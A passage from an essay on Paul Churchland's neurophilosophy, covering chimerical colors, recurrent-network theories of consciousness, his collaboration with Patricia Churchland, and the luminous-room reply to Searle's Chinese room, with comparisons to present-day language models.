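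The reply to Tiffany works, but the map argument proves less than Churchland needed. The four points in the table match two dogs and two birds, but they would match four lamps hung at the right distances from one another equally well. Adding points and dimensions makes accidental matches rarer but not impossible. Saying that the arrangement represents animals seems to require some fact about how the network acquired it or what the network does with it, and Churchland wanted to leave out these connections to the world.

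He also argued, against Fodor, that concepts must be learned. A human brain has about 100 trillion synapses, the junctions between neurons, but the genome has only billions of "letters", far too few to set the strength of each synapse. Synapses also differ so much from one person to the next that he saw no pattern for the genes to encode in compressed form. This is a good argument that genes don't specify individual synapses. But by Churchland's own account, two brains can share a concept without having a single synaptic strength in common, so differences between their synapses cannot show that the concept is learned.

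### Colors that no surface can have

Churchland's 2005 paper *Chimerical colors* applies the theory to a state space with just three dimensions, and readers can test it on their own eyes. It uses a standard model of color vision by Leo Hurvich and Dorothea Jameson. The eye has three kinds of cone cell, which respond best to long, medium and short wavelengths. Their activity levels, L, M and S, drive three kinds of "opponent" cell, each with a resting level of 50% of its maximum. If B is the brightness of the background, the levels of the opponent cells are:

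- green/red: 50 + (L − M)/2
- blue/yellow: 50 + (L + M)/4 − S/2
- white/black: 50 + (L + M + S)/6 − B/2

Light that fully activates the L and M cones and leaves the S cones inactive gives a blue/yellow value of 100, which codes for a strong yellow. Ordinary surfaces produce vectors only in a spindle-shaped region of the space. The distances within this region roughly match the similarities people find between color sensations. Churchland proposed that a color sensation is identical to such a vector.

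Tired cells can produce vectors outside the spindle. Staring at a yellow circle for twenty seconds holds the blue/yellow cells at a level they cannot sustain. If the viewer then looks at a black surface, those cells drop well below 50, while the white/black cells stay near zero. The resulting vector codes for a blue as dark as black. No surface can have this color, because a surface must be somewhat lighter than black to show any hue. Churchland printed color plates so that readers could see it. By staring at pale blue-green and then looking at orange, they could also see an orange more vivid than any surface. The model predicts that the same method will hardly work for red or green, because ordinary strong reds and greens already lie close to the edge of the space.

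Churchland tried 280 of the 2,809 possible combinations of starting color and background for ordinary afterimages and found the model strikingly accurate. He cautioned that one person's impressions were not adequate evidence and called for proper experiments on people who did not know what to expect.

Churchland was arguing against the view that no physical theory could ever predict what an experience is like. The paper is a good counterexample, since it describes in advance an experience that most readers have never had. But it relies on comparisons with familiar colors, and a reader who had never seen blue would learn little from it. Havrilla (2013), in *Complementing Churchland's Novel Strategy*, finds his use of the new predictions ambiguous. Someone who thinks that sensations merely accompany brain states would predict the same afterimages, so the afterimages support the model of color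 vision more than the claim of identity. Churchland replied to a similar objection that it makes no sense to ask why a sensation goes with its vector, any more than to ask why snow goes with *neige*. This reply holds if the sensation and the vector are the same thing, which his opponents deny.

### Consciousness and recurrent networks

In his textbook, Churchland had defended the idea that consciousness is a kind of self-perception, but he later gave it up. The nervous system constantly monitors hormones and body temperature without the person being aware of it. An inward-looking sense also raises the same problem as an outward-looking one, because we still have to explain why its representations are conscious when those of a voltmeter are not.

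His new proposal relied on recurrent networks. In a feedforward network, signals travel only from input to output. A recurrent network also has connections from later layers back to earlier ones, so an earlier layer keeps receiving processed information about its own recent activity. In *The Engine of Reason*, Churchland suggested that consciousness depends on a large loop of this kind, which links the intralaminar nuclei of the thalamus, a structure deep in the brain, with all parts of the cortex. Because the loop reaches the areas for sight, hearing and touch, it might explain why people have a single unified experience.

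Churchland then showed how recurrent connections could account for other features of consciousness. Returning signals give the network a short-term memory. They can also make one learned category easier to activate than others, which is a simple form of attention, and keep the network active without sensory input, as in dreams. If the recurrent connections shut down in deep sleep while the feedforward pathways kept working, a sleeper would lose consciousness but could still wake at an infant's cry. Other animals have the same architecture, so he concluded that consciousness has existed for at least fifty million years. Daniel Dennett, who held that human consciousness depends on culture, had dated its origin to tens of thousands of years ago.

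David Chalmers argued in the 1990s that explaining memory, attention and similar abilities leaves open why any experience accompanies them. This objection would not have moved Churchland, who thought that science could close such gaps. A more awkward objection follows from his own voltmeter. Researchers have built small recurrent networks that learn to predict the next word in simple sentences. These networks have feedback and a short-term memory, yet few people would call them conscious. Churchland allowed that one might demand more of a conscious system than his basic conditions, and he could reply that these networks lack rich attention or a union of several senses, but that reply would make recurrence at most part of the explanation.

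### The three levels of learning

The title of *Plato's Camera* compares the brain to a camera that captures the world's lasting categories rather than a single moment. The book distinguishes three levels of learning. At the first, experience changes the strengths of synapses over months and years, until a state space has stable regions. Churchland doubted that brains use backpropagation for this. He preferred Hebbian learning, in which a connection grows stronger when the neurons it connects are active together.

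The second level of learning can take seconds, because it applies existing concepts in new ways without changing the synapses. Newton, for example, came to see the moon as a projectile that is always falling toward the earth. Recurrent pathways make this possible by steering activity into a region the input alone would not have reached. Without this level, the theory could not explain how a scientist changes her mind in an afternoon. Churchland had already distinguished two kinds of learning in 1989.

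At the third level, language, schools and scientific institutions preserve what people have learned and guide what the next generation learns. Churchland thought of language mainly as a skill for following and steering the brain activity of other people. This view explains how a conversation can change someone's mind, but not what distinguishes a good argument from an effective sales pitch. Traditional epistemologists draw this distinction using logical relations between sentences. Churchland instead asks how well the resulting map guides people through the world. This test works better for a theory of planetary motion than for a mathematical proof, because it is hard to say what the proof's map should guide people through.

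### The theory and present-day networks

Today's language models also encode words as vectors, or "embeddings", in spaces with hundreds or thousands of dimensions. Churchland's method of matching two spaces without labels has a practical counterpart in *Word Translation Without Parallel Data* (2018). Alexis Conneau, Guillaume Lample and colleagues trained word vectors separately for different languages and lined up the two spaces without a dictionary. Words that landed close together were often translations of each other. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) proposes more broadly that different kinds of embedding share a structure of meaning.

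Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues examined a widely used method that, like Churchland's, compares brains and artificial networks by their patterns of similarity. They showed how it can mislead researchers about how the systems work. If two systems can have similar distances while responding to different features of the same pictures, a high score does not establish that they share a concept.

Recent papers have also returned to the question of what gives a vector its meaning. *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (2025), which cites Churchland's 1998 reply, asks this about systems that learn from text. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues that a state's content depends on what causes it and on what the system is set up to do with it. If a horse in poor light activates a network's "dog" state, that state can still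 mean "dog", and the network has misclassified the horse. This account conflicts with Churchland's view that internal structure is enough, and it offers a way to rule out the lamps.

Recent work on Churchland's old dispute with Fodor favors each of them on a different point. *Neural Hardware for the Language of Thought* (2025) argues that Fodor's classical theory of an inner language is ruled out, and lists Churchland among the earlier critics who found that it conflicted with neuroscience. But it also distinguishes nonclassical versions of the theory, so ruling out Fodor's version does not by itself establish Churchland's own theory.

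*Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands* (2026) defends a 1988 argument by Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn. Anyone who can understand "Ann introduced Bill to Claire" can also understand "Bill introduced Claire to Ann". A system that combines symbols by rules has both abilities by default, but the theory of neural networks does not predict that they go together. The paper rejects Fodor and Pylyshyn's further conclusion that networks can at best show how a brain implements a system of symbols. Current language models handle both sentences easily, so the remaining challenge is to explain why a network that has learned to understand one should also understand the other.

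## The collaboration with Patricia Churchland and the 1990 article on thinking machines

Paul and Patricia Churchland had been discussing philosophy for more than twenty-five years when they published *Could a Machine Think?* (1990) in *Scientific American*. They argued that computers following hand-written rules will probably never think, but that machines built more like brains might. The article draws on the neuroscience that Patricia began to learn in Winnipeg and passed on to her husband.

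### How the two worked

In the 1970s Patricia tried to learn the anatomy of the thalamus from a textbook, but she could not picture the whole structure from drawings of its slices and threw the book at the wall. In her memoir she recalls driving to the University of Manitoba's medical school, where the head of neuroanatomy, John Baskerville-Hyde, invited her to the first-year lectures and arranged for her to dissect a human brain. According to MacFarquhar, each evening, once the children were in bed, Patricia taught Paul what she had learned, and they talked about what it meant for philosophy.

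The Churchlands learned that the brain has no single organ of memory. MacFarquhar thinks this favored Paul's eliminative materialism, since categories such as "memory" and "belief" seemed bound to be abandoned if they matched nothing distinct in the brain. But this inference is weak, because in Paul's own theory a person's knowledge is spread over trillions of synapses, and he did not conclude that knowledge does not exist.

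Both Churchlands also took part in neurobiologist Larry Jordan's research on how the spinal cord controls walking. Jordan's team removed a cat's cerebrum under anesthesia, held the animal upright in a sling and set its paws on a treadmill. The cat still walked, and its pace changed with the speed of the treadmill or the chemical balance in its spinal cord. Patricia learned from this to look for a rhythm's source in a whole circuit rather than a single neuron. The couple made a similar point in 1990, when they wrote that no single neuron understands English, although the whole brain does.

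At the hospital Patricia met patients who were blind and did not know it. She could not imagine being in that condition and concluded that what people can imagine is a poor guide to how the mind works. This idea also became part of the 1990 article.

In San Diego, Terrence Sejnowski connected the Churchlands with work on artificial neural networks. He moved to the Salk Institute in 1989, and Patricia became a regular in his laboratory, where Francis Crick had introduced a daily tea for discussing data and large questions. Sejnowski had helped build NetTalk, a network of about 300 units that learned to read text aloud. Patricia writes that she and Paul had thought a lot about such networks but had not built one. Paul later spent much of his time simulating them on a computer.

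### Separate names and joint papers

Patricia wrote *Neurophilosophy* (1986) alone and *The Computational Brain* (1992) with Sejnowski. *Neurophilosophy* discusses at length the idea behind Paul's San Diego books, that the brain represents things as points in a state space, and she says that she and Paul developed this idea together. Paul told MacFarquhar that they had shaped each other's thinking to "an enormous extent" and that he did not know how to "unwind it".

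Paul refused Patricia's offer to add his name to her early papers because he did not want people to say that she was "sailing on Paul's coattails". He had reason to worry, since Toronto had refused to hire her and she met the same attitude at UCSD. While she was unpacking in her office there, a prominent member of the department came to tell her that he had opposed hiring any woman, and her especially. Even so, MacFarquhar notes that books and journals sometimes discuss the couple as one person.

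In 2007 Paul recalled that they had written only one paper together in the first twenty-five years of their career, "Stalking the Wild Epistemic Engine". Patricia reminded him of another, and he settled on two. The publication list from UC San Diego and Patricia's memoir together show more:

| Year | Joint work | Form |
|---|---|---|
| 1978 | "The Virtuosity of the Sensory Cortex and the Perils of Common Sense" | Two-page comment |
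| 1978 | "Internal States and Cognitive Theories" | Two-page comment |
| 1981 | Paper on functionalism and the felt qualities of experience | Article |
| 1983 | "Stalking the Wild Epistemic Engine" | Article |
| 1983 | "Information: Semantic and Information-Theoretic" | Two-page comment |
| 1990 | "Could a Machine Think?" | Magazine article |
| 1991 | "Intertheoretic Reduction: A Neuroscientist's Field Guide" | Article |
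| 1995 | "Computer IQ" | Contribution to an anniversary book |
| 1997 | "Recent Work on Consciousness" | Article |
| 1998 | *On the Contrary* | Collection of essays |
| 2000 | Foreword to John von Neumann's *The Computer and the Brain* | Foreword |
| 2000 | "The Mind-Brain Problem" | Encyclopedia article |
| 2002 | "Neural Worlds and Real Worlds" | Article |

By 1994, twenty-five years after they started at Manitoba, the Churchlands had published seven joint pieces. Paul's corrected count of two is right only for full-length papers from the Manitoba years.

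*On the Contrary* collects seventeen critical essays from 1987 to 1997. Both Churchlands are named on the cover, but a reviewer in *The New York Review of Books* notes that Paul wrote most of the essays. Robert McCauley had earlier edited *The Churchlands and Their Critics* (1996), which contains ten critical essays and ninety pages of replies by the couple.

### The Chinese room and the luminous room

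*Scientific American* printed the Churchlands' article beside one by John Searle, a philosopher at Berkeley. In *Is the Brain's Mind a Computer Program?* (1990), Searle restated the "Chinese room", a thought experiment he first published in 1980. He imagines himself in a room with baskets of Chinese symbols and a rule book in English. People outside hand in symbols, and he hands others back by following the rules, which identify symbols only by their shapes. To the people outside, his answers look like those of a native speaker, yet he understands no Chinese. Searle concluded that a computer cannot understand Chinese merely by running a program, because it also only manipulates symbols by rules. He was arguing against "strong AI", the claim that anything that runs the right program must have a mind.

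The Churchlands replied with a parody about light, set shortly after James Clerk Maxwell suggested in 1864 that light consists of electromagnetic waves. The two arguments have the same form:

| | Chinese room | Luminous room |
|---|---|---|
| Premise 1 | Programs are formal: they deal only with the shapes of symbols (syntax). | Electricity and magnetism are forces. |
| Premise 2 | Minds have contents: thoughts are about things (semantics). | The essential property of light is luminance. |
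| Premise 3 | Syntax alone is not semantics and cannot produce it. | Forces alone are not luminance and cannot produce it. |
| Conclusion | Programs alone are not minds and cannot produce them. | Electricity and magnetism are not light and cannot produce it. |

To support the third premise about light, a critic of Maxwell asks people to imagine a man waving a magnet up and down in a dark room. By Maxwell's theory he is making electromagnetic waves, but the room stays dark, so the critic concludes that light must be something else. But the man is moving the magnet about 10¹⁵ times too slowly to produce visible light. If he waves it once a second, each wave is about 300,000 kilometers long, and no eye can detect it. The premise is therefore false, even though it seems obvious to someone in the room.

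The Churchlands attacked Searle's third premise. They thought it carried "90 percent of the weight" of his conclusion, so anyone who accepted it had already given up on classical AI, the attempt to build minds from rules for manipulating symbols. They argued that the Chinese room makes the premise tempting by relying on people's ignorance of how meaning arises. They recalled that Bishop Berkeley could not understand how waves in the air could be sound, and Blake and Goethe could not conceive of light as small particles.

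The parody shows that Searle's thought experiment does not prove his third premise, though the Churchlands admitted that the premise might still be true. They even agreed with Searle that his room does not understand Chinese. The analogy is therefore looser than it first appears, because Maxwell's dark room does contain electromagnetic waves of the same kind as light.

### Why they doubted classical AI

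The case for classical AI started from a result by Alan Turing, who showed that a very simple symbol-manipulating machine can compute anything that a step-by-step procedure can. If some such procedure could produce a person's responses to the world, then a computer with the right program could produce them too, and researchers needed only to find that program. The computer would then pass the Turing test, in which a machine counts as intelligent if people cannot tell its typed answers from a human's.

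The Churchlands based their doubts on the programs' results. In 1972 the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus had objected that such programs lacked the vast background knowledge that people draw on without spelling it out. Most researchers expected bigger machines to solve the problem, but by the early 1980s extra speed and memory were bringing smaller gains. Signals travel about a million times faster in a computer than in a brain, yet computers took far longer to recognize an object. Giving a program more knowledge also made it harder to find the relevant piece in time.

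Brains work differently from ordinary computers. The retina sends almost a million signals at once, neurons respond by degrees instead of in zeros and ones, and many pathways run backward as well as forward. The Churchlands argued that a network with some of these features would have three advantages. Its units would work simultaneously, so a layer of a hundred million would take no longer than a layer of four. It would keep working after losing a few connections. It would also store what it had learned across all its connections, where any input could draw on it within milliseconds. They expected ordinary computers to remain better at long chains of simple calculations.

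The Churchlands cited the work of Carver Mead, an engineer at the California Institute of Technology, as evidence that a thinking machine would not need biological materials. Mead's group had built chips modeled on the cat's retina and the barn owl's cochlea, whose output closely resembled that of the real organs. The Churchlands did not claim that the artificial retina could see, since it had no brain to send its signals to. But they called AI in a massively parallel machine "a compelling and discernible prospect".

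### Searle's reply

Searle objected that the analogy with light fails. He argued that physicists could discover that light consists of electromagnetic waves because those waves have physical effects, whereas symbols as such have none, and scientists already know everything relevant about zeros and ones. A computer running a program does have physical effects, such as heat and noise, but defenders of strong AI cannot appeal to these effects because they hold that the hardware doesn't matter.

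This objection leaves out a third possibility. When a program runs, each physical state of the machine causes the next in a certain pattern. A defender of classical AI can claim that this causal pattern is what makes a system think, even though many materials could have it. The Churchlands said that it would take research to settle the whole dispute, and that applies to this claim too.

Searle had a better argument about interpretation. If he got bored in the room, he could decide that the symbols stood for chess moves, and an onlooker could read them as stock-market predictions. Nothing in the symbols makes one reading correct. Churchland's own theory of concepts has the same problem, as the example of the four lamps showed. The natural answer is that a system's connections to the world determine what its symbols mean. The 1990 article allows this answer, because it describes the symbols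 of classical AI as "appropriately connected to inputs and outputs". But Churchland later tried to explain meaning without such connections.

Many of Searle's critics held that the whole room understands Chinese, even if the man does not. Searle replied that if he memorized the rule book and did everything in his head, he would be the whole system and still would not understand Chinese. The computer scientist John McCarthy, who named artificial intelligence, still favored the critics' view in a letter to *Scientific American* (1990). He added that Searle had, perhaps inadvertently, said something that an experiment could test.

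Searle also denied that networks escape his argument. A serial computer, which takes one step at a time, can compute anything that a parallel one can, and researchers usually ran their networks on serial computers. He imagined a "Chinese gym" full of English speakers who act as the units and connections. None of them understands Chinese, and he saw no way for the gym as a whole to learn what the words mean.

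John Searle imagined a gym full of people simulating a neural network, none of whom understands Chinese. The Churchlands replied that no single neuron understands a language either. They also calculated that the gym was much too small, since a brain has about 10¹¹ neurons with about 10³ connections each, and a full simulation would need 10¹⁴ people, more than the populations of 10,000 earths. They expected such a system to think, though slowly, if it were assembled correctly.

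That answer undermines their claim that the Chinese room does not threaten networks. If the enormous gym could think, it is hard to see why one patient man following a rule book could not produce the same thinking by working through the calculations one at a time. Paul wanted parallel machines mainly for speed. In *Speaking Minds*, a 1995 book of interviews, he said that a serial machine could in principle compute any function but might take absurdly long to do what a mouse does. Searle was right that speed does not settle whether a system understands. The Churchlands would do better to rely on the luminous room, because it answers Searle's arguments about both networks and programs.

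Searle added that a computer simulation of digestion doesn't digest anything, and he saw no reason to expect a simulation of thinking to think. A simulated calculator does produce real sums, however, and the two sides disagree about whether thinking is more like digestion or calculation.

The Churchlands were closer to the defenders of machine minds than to Searle. In a letter to *The New York Review of Books*, Daniel Dennett declared old-fashioned AI dead but strong AI alive, and named the Churchlands among those working on it. The label fits if strong AI means only that a machine could have a mind because of how it processes information. It fits less well under Searle's definition, which says that the right program is enough for a mind on any hardware. The Churchlands took no firm position on which features of the brain a machine must share.

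### The 1994 review of Searle

Churchland criticized Searle again in 1994, when he reviewed Searle's book *The Rediscovery of the Mind* in the *London Review of Books*. Searle held that brains cause conscious states but that no physical description can capture them, because they are subjective and brain states are objective. Churchland took "subjective" to mean that John knows his own pain by introspection, as nobody else can. He compared the argument to a plainly bad one, that aspirin and acetylsalicylic acid must be different substances because John knows that aspirin relieves pain but does not know that acetylsalicylic acid does. They are the same substance, and both arguments fail because how someone knows about a thing does not settle what it is.

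Searle had said that he meant a difference in the states themselves, not in how people know about them. Churchland replied that Searle was assuming what he had to prove. He also questioned the claim that brain processes cause conscious states without being those states. He compared it to the explanation in a *Betty Crocker* microwave cookbook that microwaves make molecules vibrate, the vibration causes friction, and the friction causes heat. The writers had missed that the motion of the molecules is itself the heat.

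A reader, William Dowling, wrote to the magazine that physics may explain the heat of a stove but not what John feels when he holds his hand over it. Churchland had anticipated this objection in the review, arguing that a theory of heat does not cover the sensation because that requires a theory of the brain, which scientists had only begun to build. This is a fair answer to the claim that scientists will never explain the sensation, but it is not evidence that they will.

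A reviewer of *On the Contrary* accused the Churchlands of wavering between denying that consciousness exists and reducing it to brain activity. Paul's position was more consistent. He thought beliefs might not exist, but in *Speaking Minds* he said he did not expect science to eliminate the felt qualities of sensation, because neural theory could explain them.

### The forecast and present AI

The Churchlands were right that training networks would achieve more than writing rules. Matthew Brown, whose dissertation Paul Churchland supervised, connects this view to current systems in *Why We Should Be Reading Paul Churchland Right Now* (2026), an essay on the Blog of the APA. He points out that language models still consist of layers of units joined by weighted connections. They also draw readily on the kind of background knowledge that classical AI could not handle.

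Churchland was less accurate about the hardware. In *Speaking Minds* he said that simulation on standard machines limited the size of networks, and that the field needed chips that were physically networks. Engineers instead kept simulating networks on digital chips, which now do many calculations at once. In 2024 Patricia wrote of language models with more than a hundred billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Paul also expected better methods to replace backpropagation, which is still the standard way to train a network. He thought AI would be able to help people devise scientific theories in perhaps fifteen or twenty years, and that large electronic networks would eventually think about ten million times as fast as people.

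Today's networks also differ from brains in structure. Brown notes that transformers, the design behind language models, have largely replaced recurrent networks. He considers the change philosophically unimportant because transformers perform some of the same functions. His view is plausible for Churchland's account of concepts but not for his account of consciousness, which depends on recurrent connections. A language model takes in each word it has produced before producing the next, but this feedback passes through its output, not between its layers.

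Brown argues that people who deny that language models reason often rely on folk psychology. If Churchland is right, reasoning is the transformation of vectors in a space that maps the subject, and a language model does that. Brown adds that such a model gets much of its knowledge secondhand, through language, which Churchland thought a poor medium for representing the world. A fluent conversation alone would not have convinced Churchland that a machine reasons, since he and Patricia rejected the Turing test as sufficient proof of a mind. He wanted a test of what goes on inside the machine.

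Brown offers all this as what Churchland "might" say, and quotes no comment by Churchland on language models or the risks of AI. In her memoir, Patricia observes that present AI systems have no motivations or emotions and do not need to find food or care for offspring, but she presents this only as her own view.
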